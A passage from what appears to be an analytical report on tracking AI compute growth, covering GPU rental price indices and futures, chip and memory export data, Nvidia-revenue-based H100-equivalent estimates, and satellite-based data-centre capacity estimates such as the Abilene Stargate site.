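| 4th quarter 2024 | $3.91 | $2.85–3.15 | $1.90–2.10 | $2.00 |
| July 2025 | $2.79 | $2.25–3.00 | $1.70–2.00 | $1.85 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 | $1.70 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.50–2.05 | $1.78 |
| February 2026 | $2.83 | Sold out | $1.80–2.35 | $2.08 |
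| March 2026 | $2.80 | Sold out | $2.00–2.70 | $2.35 |
| April 2026 | – | Sold out | $2.10–2.70 | $2.40 |

The one-year rental price rose by 38% between October and March, returning to its level of two years earlier, while the composite index fell by 1%. Anyone who watched only the composite would have missed the shortage, even though the composite updates hourly and the survey only monthly. The on-demand column did not show the shortage either until the chips ran out.

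Rental prices rose faster for newer chips. The investor Tunguz reported that Ornn's B200 price rose 114%, from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 about six weeks later. Silicon Data's B200 index rose 24% in March, while its H100 index barely moved.

The signals conflict for late November 2026. *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, in The Information, described a sudden excess of supply. The technology writer Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that SpaceX, which rents out chips in its own data centres, had cut its price for Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200 and B300) from $15.50 to about $11. The AI developer Anthropic had also handed back chips. In early December, brokers told The Information that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to rent out servers they no longer needed.

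Yet EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported that the B200 rose over the week to $9.52 an hour on 28 November, while the B300 fell to $10.85. The H100 and H200 also rose. The excess may therefore have begun with the newest and most expensive chips, or it may not yet have reached the prices EconoTimes follows. These are "implied" prices, so they can't be compared directly with the B200 figures from the spring.

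### What a rise or fall means

A rise in the price of an ageing chip is informative because the price should normally fall. A new generation does more work per dollar of hardware and electricity, so customers will pay less for the old one. Before late 2025, most people in the industry expected the H100's price to fall for this reason as the Blackwell chips arrived.

Between the end of 2024 and October 2025, the one-year price fell by about 1.5% a month. If it had kept falling at that rate for another five months, it would have gone from $1.70 to about $1.58 in March 2026. The actual price was $2.35, which is 49% higher. A similar price rise for a new chip would be harder to interpret, because customers may simply be discovering what it can do.

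Resale prices offer a partial check. Hashrate Index's *Announcement* lists an asking price of $246,000 for a complete refurbished server with eight H100s, or $30,750 per chip. At $2.74 an hour, a chip rented out continuously would bring in that much in about 15 months, before electricity and other costs. A buyer at this price must expect the H100 to have customers for well over a year, although an asking price does not prove that anyone has paid it.

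Still, a shortage doesn't show whether AI scaling is speeding up or slowing down. SemiAnalysis gives evidence of both strong demand and restricted supply in early 2026. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to over $25 billion in about a quarter. But contract prices for some types of memory had risen to four or five times their level a year earlier, and server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen. Some operators responded by delaying or abandoning new clusters, which pushed up the rent on existing chips and slowed growth in the total supply of compute.

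The opposite can happen when new chips arrive in large numbers. In an invented example, the world's stock of compute grew by 60% last year and grows by 80% this year, from 10 million to 18 million H100-equivalents. At last year's rental price, customers would want only 16 million, so the price has to fall until they want the other 2 million. If every 1% cut in the price raises demand by about 1%, the price will fall by about 11%. The lower index would look like a sign of a weaker market, even though scaling had sped up.

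Some of the chips that came up for rent in November 2026 may have moved from one group of users to another. Parekh suggests that new US restrictions on Chinese firms' remote use of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia could make more capacity available to American labs. If so, the rental price could fall even if the total number of chips in the world did not change.

The price of AI output is another possible measure of demand. Developers charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) found that token prices and GPU rental prices moved in opposite directions in 2026. More efficient software can make tokens cheaper without making chips less scarce, so neither price can be used as a proxy for the other.

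### Joining prices across chip generations

An H100 index becomes less useful as customers move to newer chips. Fewer providers advertise the old chip, and those that remain may be small or unusual. Large labs may also renew their existing H100 contracts, which keeps those chips off the open market. The index can then rise or fall for reasons that have little to do with the supply of new compute.

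The Baltic Exchange faced a mild version of this problem with its new standard Capesize, which earns only about 8% to 15% more a day than the old one. A B200 cost about twice as much to rent as an H100 in mid-2026, but how many H100s it can replace depends on the work. If a B200 does a job twice as fast as an H100, the job costs the same on a B200 at $5.30 an hour as on an H100 at $2.65. If the B200 is three times as fast, an H100 is worth only $1.77 an hour for that job. SemiAnalysis notes that H100s can still be the best value for training, while very large models often run best on the latest systems.

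The price gap between chip generations also changes quickly. According to Tunguz, the B200's premium over the H200 grew from $0.28 to $1.80 an hour. If the smaller figure dates from early March 2026, the H200 cost $2.03 then and $3.15 in mid-April. To make B200 prices comparable with H200 prices, an analyst joining the two series would have divided them by 1.14 in March but by 1.57 in April. If the B200 later cost $4.00, the March divisor would give an H200 equivalent of $3.52 and the April divisor $2.55.

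Even neighbouring chip models don't keep a stable price ratio. Compute Desk found that the B200 and B300 switched places as the more expensive chip in private deals four times in two months. In the EconoTimes figures, the B300's premium shrank from about 27% to 14% in the last week of November. Publishing both series for a year, as the Baltic Exchange did, would average out some of this variation, but a chip's relative value can change permanently during the year.

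A chained index avoids choosing one conversion rate:

**New index = old index × weighted average of (new price ÷ old price)**

The average covers only chips with a price on both dates, so a new model enters once it has two prices, and only the change in its price affects the index. Each chip's weight could be its share of rental spending. In the week to 28 November, the B200's price rose by 4.7% and the B300's fell by 5.7%. With equal weights, the index would have fallen by 0.5%.

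However, a chained index misses the saving when customers switch to a better chip. If a B200 rents for $5.30 an hour and does the work of 2.5 H100s, each H100-hour of work costs $2.12, which is 18% less than renting an H100 at $2.60. The chained index would show no change if both rental prices stayed the same. An index of price per unit of work would record the saving, but it would have to assume a performance figure that varies from job to job.

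The chained index is better for early warning because it measures changes in scarcity without requiring an exact conversion between chips. A company estimating the cost of training a model next year would need the price per unit of work instead.

### Futures and the forward curve

A futures contract on a rental index lets two parties settle the difference between an agreed price and the index for a given month. CME Group, an American exchange operator, plans such contracts for the H100 and B200 chips. They will use Silicon Data's neocloud prices, according to CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*. Each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, or one chip for a month, so a one-cent change in the hourly price changes its value by $7.30.

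Suppose an AI company will need 1,000 H100s next June. It buys 1,000 June contracts at $2.70. If the index for June turns out to be $3.20, the company receives $365,000, which helps pay its higher rent. The protection is imperfect if the company pays a different kind of price from the one the index tracks. During the shortage of early 2026, the price of one-year rental contracts rose much faster than Silicon Data's on-demand H100 index, so futures on that index would have covered only part of the increase.

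CME Group (2026) announced that it would launch compute futures on 5 October, subject to regulatory review. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, then asked for public comments on compute derivatives in August (PYMNTS, *CFTC Prepares to Draft Rules for Trading Compute Derivatives Contracts*, 2026). Don Wilson, whose trading firm DRW has invested in Silicon Data, told a CFTC advisory committee that a long comment period would be a mistake. Terry Duffy, CME's chief executive, objected that the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product (Bautzer, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*, 2026).

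In September, *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* (Campbell) reported that CME would not have approval in time for the October launch. By late October, the CFTC had received more than 100 responses (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*), and Duffy hoped for approval "sooner rather than later" (Basar, 2026, *CME on Track for Record Year*). In mid-November, CME's website still listed the launch for later in the year, pending review.

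Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), a rival operator, announced plans in May for futures on Ornn's index. In July it announced plans for a contract on the compute exchange NATIVX's index, which adjusts the price of computing for energy use. If both operators go ahead, their H100 contracts could settle at different prices in the same month. At the May peak, the gap between the Ornn and Silicon Data indices would have been worth around $400 on 730 GPU-hours.

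Futures would add a forward curve, a series of prices for different future months. CME plans to list contracts up to 36 months ahead, and turning a blank wafer into a working server takes much less time than that. Prices for distant months would therefore reflect traders' expectations about new factories, data centres and power supplies as well as chips already on order.

Forward prices for computing could each contain more separate information than forward prices for oil do. Traders can store oil when it is cheap and sell it later, which links today's price to next year's, but nobody can store an unused hour of computing. If traders expected a shortage in 2028, the price for 2028 could rise while today's stayed low.

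An H100 futures curve will usually slope downwards because the chip is getting older, so the slope alone is weak evidence of a coming glut. Changes in the price for one fixed month are more useful. If the price for December 2027 rose from $2.10 to $2.50 within a few weeks while the current price stayed at $2.70, traders would have become more worried about a shortage in that month. The curve would not show whether they expected more demand or less supply. A futures price can also include a premium that buyers pay for certainty, and a few trades can move the price in a small market.

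Kalshi and Silicon Data already publish forward curves, and private contracts offer another way to estimate one. Ignoring interest and prepayments, a two-year rate is the average of the rates for the first and second years:

**Second-year rate = 2 × two-year rate − one-year rate**

If a provider charges $2.35 an hour on a one-year contract and $2.20 on a two-year contract, the implied price for the second year is $2.05. The two-year rate may include a discount for the longer commitment, in which case the provider expects a second-year price above $2.05.

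## Shipments of chips, memory and servers

Measures of quantity can help show whether a change in rental prices comes from demand or supply, but no government counts AI chips as they leave the factory. Forecasters have to use figures such as customs returns, monthly sales and quarterly accounts, which governments and companies publish for other reasons. Nearly all of these figures are in money rather than numbers of chips, so a rise in chip prices can look like a rise in shipments.

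| Signal | What it records | Published | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory spot prices | Small sales for immediate delivery | Daily | Small part of the market |
| South Korean exports | Value of chips leaving the country | Three times a month, within days | Mixes price with quantity |
| Memory contract prices | Terms for large buyers | Monthly | Leave out high-bandwidth memory |
| Taiwanese exports | Value of all goods leaving the island | Monthly, after about 8 days | Much broader than AI |
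| TSMC revenue | Sales to all customers | Monthly, after 10 days | Includes phone chips |
| Taiwanese export orders | New orders from foreign buyers | Monthly, after about 20 days | Buyers can cancel |
| US imports | Value of servers and processors arriving | Monthly, after about 5 weeks | Codes don't separate AI hardware |
| Nvidia data-centre revenue | Sales of AI chips and related equipment | Quarterly, after 3 to 4 weeks | Slow, and mixes price with quantity |

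### Memory prices

An AI server needs high-bandwidth memory next to its processors, ordinary DRAM as working memory, and NAND flash for storage. Large buyers negotiate contract prices with memory makers, usually every month or quarter. Traders also sell smaller amounts on a spot market, where prices change daily. Spot prices react first, but contracts cover far more of the memory that goes into servers.

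The contract price of a standard DRAM chip rose from $45 in July 2026 to $51 in November, according to the Korean news article *韓 11월 수출 1216억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 절반 넘었다* (박, 2026). The monthly increase slowed from 4% in October to 2% in November. The price of a standard NAND chip fell by 8% in November, from $30.60 to $28.20. Storage (NAND) may therefore have become less scarce while working memory (DRAM) was still getting scarcer.

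These prices show scarcity in parts that every AI server needs, but phones and personal computers use the same parts. The price of ordinary DRAM can also rise because supply falls, even if demand doesn't grow. 박 explains that memory makers have moved production towards high-bandwidth memory, which leaves less capacity for ordinary DRAM. The price of high-bandwidth memory would be a better guide to AI demand, but makers and chip designers set it in private contracts, often a year ahead.

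Expensive memory can also slow the growth of AI computing, as it did in early 2026, so a forecaster should not treat a rise in memory prices as a sign of faster scaling unless shipments are rising as well.

### South Korea's exports

Two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory are based in South Korea, where the customs service publishes export figures unusually quickly. It releases figures for the first ten days of each month and then for the first 20, and the trade ministry publishes the full month's figures on the first day of the next month.

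| Period in November 2026 | Published | Chip exports | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st to 10th | 11 November | about $16.6 billion | – |
| 1st to 20th | 23 November | $38.47 billion | 294% |
| Full month | 1 December | $62.98 billion | 265% |

The ten-day value comes from EconoTimes' *South Korea Sets First 10-Day November Export Record as Chip Shipments Surge* (2026), which reports that chips made up 49.7% of the $33.5 billion in total exports. The other figures come from Xinhua's *S. Korea's exports more than double in 1st 20 days of November* (2026) and *S. Korea's exports hit all-time high in November on AI boom* (2026).

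Scaling up the early figures by working days gives a poor forecast of the month's total. The first 20 days of November had 16 working days and the whole month had 23, counting each Saturday as half a day. Multiplying the 20-day figure of $38.47 billion by 23/16 gives $55.3 billion, 12% below the actual total, because exporters shipped more per day at the end of the month. Comparing the first 20 days with the same days a year earlier avoids most of this problem, but in November it overstated the month's growth.

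Price is a bigger problem. The dollar value of chip exports was 3.65 times that of a year earlier, but if the average price had tripled, the quantity would have grown by only 22%. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI demand drives South Korean exports to record*, the trade ministry gave higher memory prices as one reason for the record, alongside demand for high-bandwidth memory and data-centre storage.

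The record value of chip exports in November may not reflect a record quantity. Exports were worth 4.4% more than in September, the previous record month, but the DRAM contract price rose by 6.3% over the same two months. A precise correction for price changes would need prices for high-bandwidth memory and for each kind of storage.

China's figures are even less related to AI chips. Its chip exports rose by 96% to $177 billion in the first half of 2026, but James (2026), in *China claims chip exports nearly doubled to $177 billion*, notes that memory prices inflated the increase. James also puts the value of the average exported chip at about a dollar, whereas an AI processor costs tens of thousands of dollars.

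Export categories can also mislead, because a rise in computer exports doesn't necessarily mean more servers. South Korea's computer exports rose by 410% in November to $7.13 billion, which Xinhua attributes to solid-state drives, storage devices that customs officials count under computers. Export figures by country also show only where goods go next. The Korea Times' *Korea's monthly exports hit $121.6 bil. in November on record chip sales* (2026) reports that total exports to China rose by 154% and those to the United States by 153%, but a Korean memory chip that goes to a factory in China may end up in a phone in Europe.

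### Taiwan's monthly figures

TSMC publishes its revenue on about the tenth of each month. Its October revenue was a record NT$586.89 billion, up 59.7% from a year earlier and 14.7% from September. *台積電10月營收衝上5,868億元！再創單月歷史新高、年增近6成* (黃, 2026) attributes the jump to the new iPhone season as well as to demand for AI chips. *TSMC posts record quarterly revenue, highest-ever September sales* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) reports that analysts also credited both phones and AI for September's sales.

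TSMC doesn't break down its monthly revenue by product, but every quarter it reports the share of wafer revenue from each manufacturing process. In the third quarter of 2026, its 3-nanometre process supplied 33% and its 5-nanometre process 28% (황, 2026, *TSMC, 10월 매출 5869억 대만달러 '역대 최대'⋯전년比 59.7% 급증*). AI processors and phone processors share these production lines, so the split doesn't show how much of the revenue came from AI.

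A single month is also a noisy measure. TSMC's revenue fell 0.6% in September before it jumped in October. Its three-month total rose 8% from the period ending in September to the one ending in October.

Exchange rates add a smaller error. TSMC earns most of its revenue in US dollars but reports monthly sales in Taiwan dollars, so a weaker Taiwan dollar raises the reported figure even if the company sells no more chips. October's revenue comes to $18.46 billion at the rate TSMC assumed in its fourth-quarter forecast, NT$31.8 to the US dollar. EconoTimes' *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co. Reports 59.7% October Revenue Gain* (2026) gives $17.88 billion, 3% less.

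Taiwan's total exports were $96.76 billion in October, according to EconoTimes. They include the racks that Taiwanese companies assemble, so they cover a later stage of the supply chain than TSMC's revenue does. The value of a rack includes its imported memory, so a rise in Korean memory prices raises Korean exports first and Taiwanese exports some weeks later. A forecaster could mistake the two increases for independent signs of growth.

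Taiwan's economics ministry also surveys companies about new export orders. Orders come before shipments, so they can give earlier notice even though the ministry publishes the survey later in the month than the export figures. Taiwanese companies fill many of these orders from factories in China, Mexico and elsewhere, so the orders do not match Taiwan's exports. During a shortage, buyers may also order the same equipment from several suppliers and cancel what they don't need.

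### US imports

Servers usually enter the United States shortly before a data centre installs them, so US import records give less warning than Asian export records but are closer to actual use. The Census Bureau publishes the import records about five weeks after the end of each month. Customs codes describe the type of machine, not its purpose, so an AI server can share a code with an ordinary office server.

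The codes for processors have the same weakness, and anyone who used them to follow AI scaling in 2023 would have got the direction wrong. World imports of processors fell 15%, from $356 billion in 2022 to $304 billion in 2023, which OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* attributes to companies running down their stocks. In the same year, the computing power of new AI chips rose about sixfold, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI.

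Processor imports also understate American purchases, because many chips enter the United States inside servers assembled in Asia and Mexico. A forecaster needs both the server and the processor codes, and has to avoid counting a chip twice if it enters the country as a part, leaves for assembly and comes back in a server.

Tariffs can shift the timing of imports without changing demand. American importers rushed to bring in goods in early 2025, and US goods imports then fell by about a fifth in April, when new tariffs took effect. Suppose a company needs 100 servers a month and moves half of April's delivery to March. Its imports rise to 150 in March and fall to 50 in April, although it still installs 100 servers each month. Averaging the months on both sides of a tariff deadline removes most of the effect but delays the signal.

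### Nvidia's quarterly revenue

Nvidia's accounts are the slowest of these sources but the most closely tied to AI chips. The company divides its data-centre revenue into networking equipment and compute, which covers processors, servers and a small amount of software and cloud services. In the three quarters to October 2025, data-centre revenue was $131.4 billion, of which $111.0 billion was compute.

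Nvidia's revenue grows when it sells more chips, raises its prices or moves customers to a more expensive model. The quarterly total doesn't show changes within the quarter, and it leaves out chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Google's spending on its own chips shows up mainly in the accounts of Broadcom, which helps design them and arranges their manufacture.

### From revenue to H100-equivalents

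Epoch AI uses company accounts to estimate how much computing power the main chip designers have sold. For Nvidia, the method has two steps:

**Chips sold = revenue ÷ average price per chip**

**H100-equivalents = chips sold × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)**

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines peak speed as the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, because AI companies now widely use 8-bit numbers to train and serve models. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

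Nvidia's first large sales of Blackwell chips provide a simple example. The company earned about $11 billion from them in the quarter to January 2025, according to Epoch AI, which assumes a price of $33,000 to $42,000 for the B200, the main model at the time. Dividing the revenue by the geometric mean of those prices, about $37,200, gives roughly 296,000 chips. According to Nvidia's specifications, a B200 in its usual configuration is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so the quarter's Blackwell sales were equivalent to about 740,000 H100s.

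At a price of $42,000 a chip, the estimate would be 655,000 H100-equivalents, and at $33,000 it would be 833,000. It is also uncertain how revenue divides between models and how much of it comes from complete servers. The upper bound of Epoch AI's published 90% intervals is typically about twice the lower bound. An interval that wide around 740,000 would run from about 520,000 to 1,050,000.

Outsiders had one good chance to check the method when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed how many chips of the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and the Blackwell generation the company had sold outside China by October 2025. The last row of the table counts each Hopper chip as one H100 and each Blackwell chip as 2.5 H100s.

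| Sales to October 2025 | Epoch AI's model | Nvidia's disclosure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper chips | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Blackwell chips | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| All chips | 6.84 million | 7 million | −2% |
| H100-equivalents | 10.7 million | 11.5 million | −7% |

The errors for the two generations nearly cancel in the number of chips but not in computing power, because the model undercounts the faster chips. The 7% difference is still small compared with the published intervals, and Nvidia's use of round numbers may account for part of it.

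The assumed price is the most likely source of a sudden error. Epoch AI estimates that the extra memory in an H200 cost Nvidia about $1,000 and would have raised the selling price by $4,000 if the company kept its usual gross margin of 75%. If high-bandwidth memory became $10 a gigabyte more expensive, a B300, which has 288 gigabytes, would cost $2,880 more to make. At the same margin, its price would rise by $11,520, from about $43,000 to $54,500. An analyst who estimated shipments from Nvidia's revenue and kept using the old price would then overcount the chips by 27%. The error would be smaller if Nvidia absorbed some of the cost.

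The estimates for other designers rely on less direct evidence. For Google's chips, Epoch AI estimates what each one costs to make, adds Broadcom's profit margin and divides Google's estimated spending by the result. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, shipments rose by about 65% to roughly 800,000 chips in Broadcom's third fiscal quarter of 2026, and their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. Computing power grew faster than shipments because of a shift to faster models. Epoch AI has least confidence in its figures for Amazon.

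H100-equivalents also leave out a chip's memory and its connections to other chips, which can limit how fast it runs a model. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold over a year, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. Counting H100-equivalents therefore measures reasonably well how much hardware is coming into use, but it can badly understate how much work that hardware will do.

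### The total stock and its growth

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were in operation. The lower figure assumes that chips enter use a quarter after they are sold. If the total has kept growing 2.6-fold a year, sales would have reached about 48 million H100-equivalents by the end of November 2026, with about 38 million in operation.

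Separate figures in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) put the combined capacity of more than 60 large sites at about 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, or 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. That implies a total of about 44 million, compared with about 35 million at the end of July if the 2025 sales figure grew by the same 2.6-fold a year. Some of the sites were still under construction, which could explain part of the gap. Both totals are plausible given the uncertainty in the underlying estimates.

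Growth estimates depend on whether they measure total capacity or quarterly additions. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found that total capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The 90% interval is 2.7 to 4.1, according to the summary *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026). Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which means they double every nine months.

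The lower figure leaves out the surge of 2023, which raises any average that starts in 2022, so it is not evidence that growth slowed during 2026. There are some signs that additions have slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant. It may also reflect a gap between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Customers who expect a better chip within months may put off buying the current one, and a forecaster could easily mistake that delay for a lasting slowdown.

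### Stockpiles, re-exports and smuggling

A sold chip may sit in a warehouse, or in a data hall without power. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the stockpile equals about 600,000 H100-equivalents. This is a little over 1% of the estimated world total but a much larger share of China's, and releasing the stockpile could look like a sudden rise in Chinese computing.

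Epoch AI estimates where chips end up from customs records and estimates of domestic production. It estimates that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Re-exports make such estimates difficult. Much of what Hong Kong exports comes from somewhere else. In 2025 it accounted for 11% of the world's exports of AI-related goods, almost as much as Taiwan's 12%, according to figures from the insurer Allianz Trade in Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*.

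Re-exports also inflate any sum of national exports. Suppose South Korea exports $5,000 of memory to Taiwan, where a factory mounts it in a processor. The processor goes to Mexico, where an assembler puts it in a server for the United States. The memory is counted in three countries' exports, so it adds $15,000 to the total instead of $5,000. If manufacturers add another country to the route, world exports rise even if chip production stays the same.

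Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, which gives some traders a reason to falsify records. One way to look for smuggling is to compare both countries' records of the same trade. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At about $35,000 for each chip in an H100 server, the missing $3.2 billion would buy around 91,000 chips. The records can also differ for innocent reasons, for example when one country records where goods were made and the other records where they last came from.

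Other evidence suggests that the total is much larger. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts, and Epoch AI puts a data centre's total power at roughly twice that of its chips. If the estimate refers to whole data centres, it corresponds to about 1.1 million H100s, or 12 times as many as the Malaysian gap would buy. The two figures cover different routes and possibly different periods, but comparing one pair of countries is clearly not a reliable way to find most of the trade. Besides shipments through South-East Asia, *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) found evidence of Chinese universities acquiring restricted chips.

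Chinese companies can also rent chips that stay abroad. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. Customs records would correctly show that a rented server was in Malaysia, but not that its user was in China. Smuggling and remote use affect estimates of the world total much less, provided Nvidia recorded the original sale.

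### How much notice shipments give

A finished wafer typically takes two to six months to go through packaging and server assembly. TSMC's October revenue, published on 10 November, covers wafers that were by then nearly four weeks old on average. The revenue figure could therefore give about one to five months' notice of changes in the supply of racks, though less where TSMC also did the packaging. The first ten-day export figure for high-bandwidth memory could also give early notice, because the memory goes through the same later stages and the figure comes out only days after shipment.

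Nvidia's accounts give far less warning. The company reports revenue from a chip sold in the middle of a quarter about ten weeks after the sale. If the chip takes 13 weeks to go from sale to use, that leaves only about three weeks of warning.

These are calculations from typical lead times, and no published study appears to test how well exports, TSMC's revenue or Nvidia's revenue predict later totals of AI compute. Such a study would have little data, because Epoch AI's series begins in 2022, just before the boom, and contains no contraction. Nvidia's revenue would also look like a better predictor than it is, because analysts use it to calculate much of the total. Korean exports and TSMC's revenue would be a fairer test, but that test would still need an independent measure of the chips in operation, such as data centres' power use.

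## Data-centre building and electricity contracts

Construction and power records can give earlier warning than TSMC's revenue or Korean exports, since work on a site begins long before its chips arrive. But developers delay or drop many plans, so the value of each record depends on how far along the project is.

| Stage | What has happened | Where it shows | Approximate time until use |
|---|---|---|---|
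| Announced | The developer has named a site or asked for power | Press releases, grid requests | 2 to 7 years |
| Contracted | The developer has signed for power, equipment or a lease | Company accounts, regulators' files | 1 to 4 years |
| Under construction | Builders have cleared the land | Satellite images, permits, construction spending | 1 to 2 years |
| Energised | The site has a working power supply | Substations, thermal images | Weeks to months |
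| In use | Chips are doing work for customers | Company statements | – |

Projects don't always go through these stages in order. A developer may start building before signing a power contract, and a large site can have some halls in use while others are still steel frames.

### Estimating capacity from satellite images

Epoch AI maintains a public database of large AI data centres. Its *Methodology* says that researchers find sites through news reports, company statements and searches for freshly cleared land. Low-resolution satellite images, which Epoch AI can get roughly every three days if the sky is clear, show when builders clear the ground and finish the roofs. Sharper commercial images show the cooling units, backup generators and substation that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse.

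Permits fill some of the gaps, often giving the number of buildings and a planned completion date. Developers also need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, whose combined capacity often matches the site's peak demand. Generator capacity is becoming a less reliable guide to peak demand, because more of the largest sites now have much less backup than they would need to run at full power.

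Almost all the electricity that servers use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power they can draw. The researchers count the cooling units and their fans, and estimate each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of products. Two formulas then give the site's power:

**IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

**Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE**

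IT power is what the servers and network equipment can draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the site's total power to its IT power. The usual assumption is 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for others.

At a Google building in Omaha, for example, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which implies a cooling capacity of about 212 MW. Cooling capacity lies between IT power and total facility power, so with a PUE of 1.2 the servers could draw between 175 and 210 MW.

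The next step converts power into chips:

**Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead)**

The overhead, 1.74 for Nvidia's large Blackwell racks, covers the network and the rest of the server. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists 103 MW of IT power for each building at that Texas site. Nvidia rates the B200 chips in these racks at up to 1,200 watts each, so the formula gives about 49,000 chips per building. Crusoe, which built the site, has disclosed a figure of 50,000.

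Most sites have no such check. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so if it estimates 500 MW, the true value is probably between 360 and 700 MW. Epoch AI tuned the cooling model on the same data it used to measure the model's errors, so the model may do worse on new sites. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts (GW) for a single building. The model doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious external fans.

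The database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Its total can rise when researchers find more existing sites, so a forecaster should compare the same group of sites over time.

### Abilene from cleared land to operation

Abilene is the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion project involving OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. The table gives the current estimates in the database.

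| Date | Event | IT power in operation | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2024 | Builders clear land for buildings 1 and 2 | 0 | Satellite image |
| 26 September 2025 | Building 1 opens | 103 MW | Images and Crusoe's announcement |
| 24 December 2025 | Building 2 opens | 206 MW | State filing and images |
| 23 May 2026 | Buildings 3 and 4 open | 412 MW | Images and an Oracle post |
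| 10 September 2026 | Buildings 5 and 6 open | 618 MW | Oracle's earnings call |
| 1 November 2026 | Buildings 7 and 8 open | 824 MW | Comparison with building 3 |

The first building took 16 months from land clearing to operation. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* dates the start of vertical construction to September 2024. Construction from that point to operation took 12 months, the fastest Cleanview has measured.

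The estimates of the buildings' size were good, but the estimated opening dates were too early. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that the site's total facility power would pass 1 GW in July 2026. That requires seven buildings at about 147 MW each, and the seventh probably opened in November 2026, four months later than forecast.

A larger mistake was about how much capacity was already running. On 17 April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted four buildings in operation, with a total facility power of 0.6 GW. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational. That is almost exactly the IT power of two buildings, so the estimate for the site was twice the true figure. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that the researchers then moved the opening of buildings 3 and 4 from 1 April to late May, and the opening of the last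 two from July to November. Buildings 3 and 4 had looked complete in a satellite image from March. One of the few hints that they weren't fully working was that fewer cars were parked outside them than outside the first two.

Oracle's September figure of 618 MW is exactly six times 103 MW, but it isn't an independent test, because Crusoe had already disclosed each building's power and the researchers took the opening date of buildings 5 and 6 from Oracle. No such disclosure supports the November date for the last two buildings. Epoch AI reasoned that building 8 in March 2026 looked much like building 3 in September 2025, seven months before building 3 began operating in April. The database now dates building 3's opening to late May, which by the same reasoning puts building 8's in the second half of November.

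Errors of this size matter when compute is growing quickly. If every site's estimated opening date was two months too early and capacity was growing 2.6-fold a year, the estimate of total capacity would be about 17% too high.

Chips can also be out of service after a building opens. Abilene went offline for days at a time in its first winter because of power and cooling problems, according to a report by The Information that Cleanview cites.

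OpenAI also dropped a plan to expand the site to 2.1 GW, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW. A forecaster who recorded OpenAI's decision as a cancellation would have mistaken a change of owner for a slowdown.

### Late projects and missing projects

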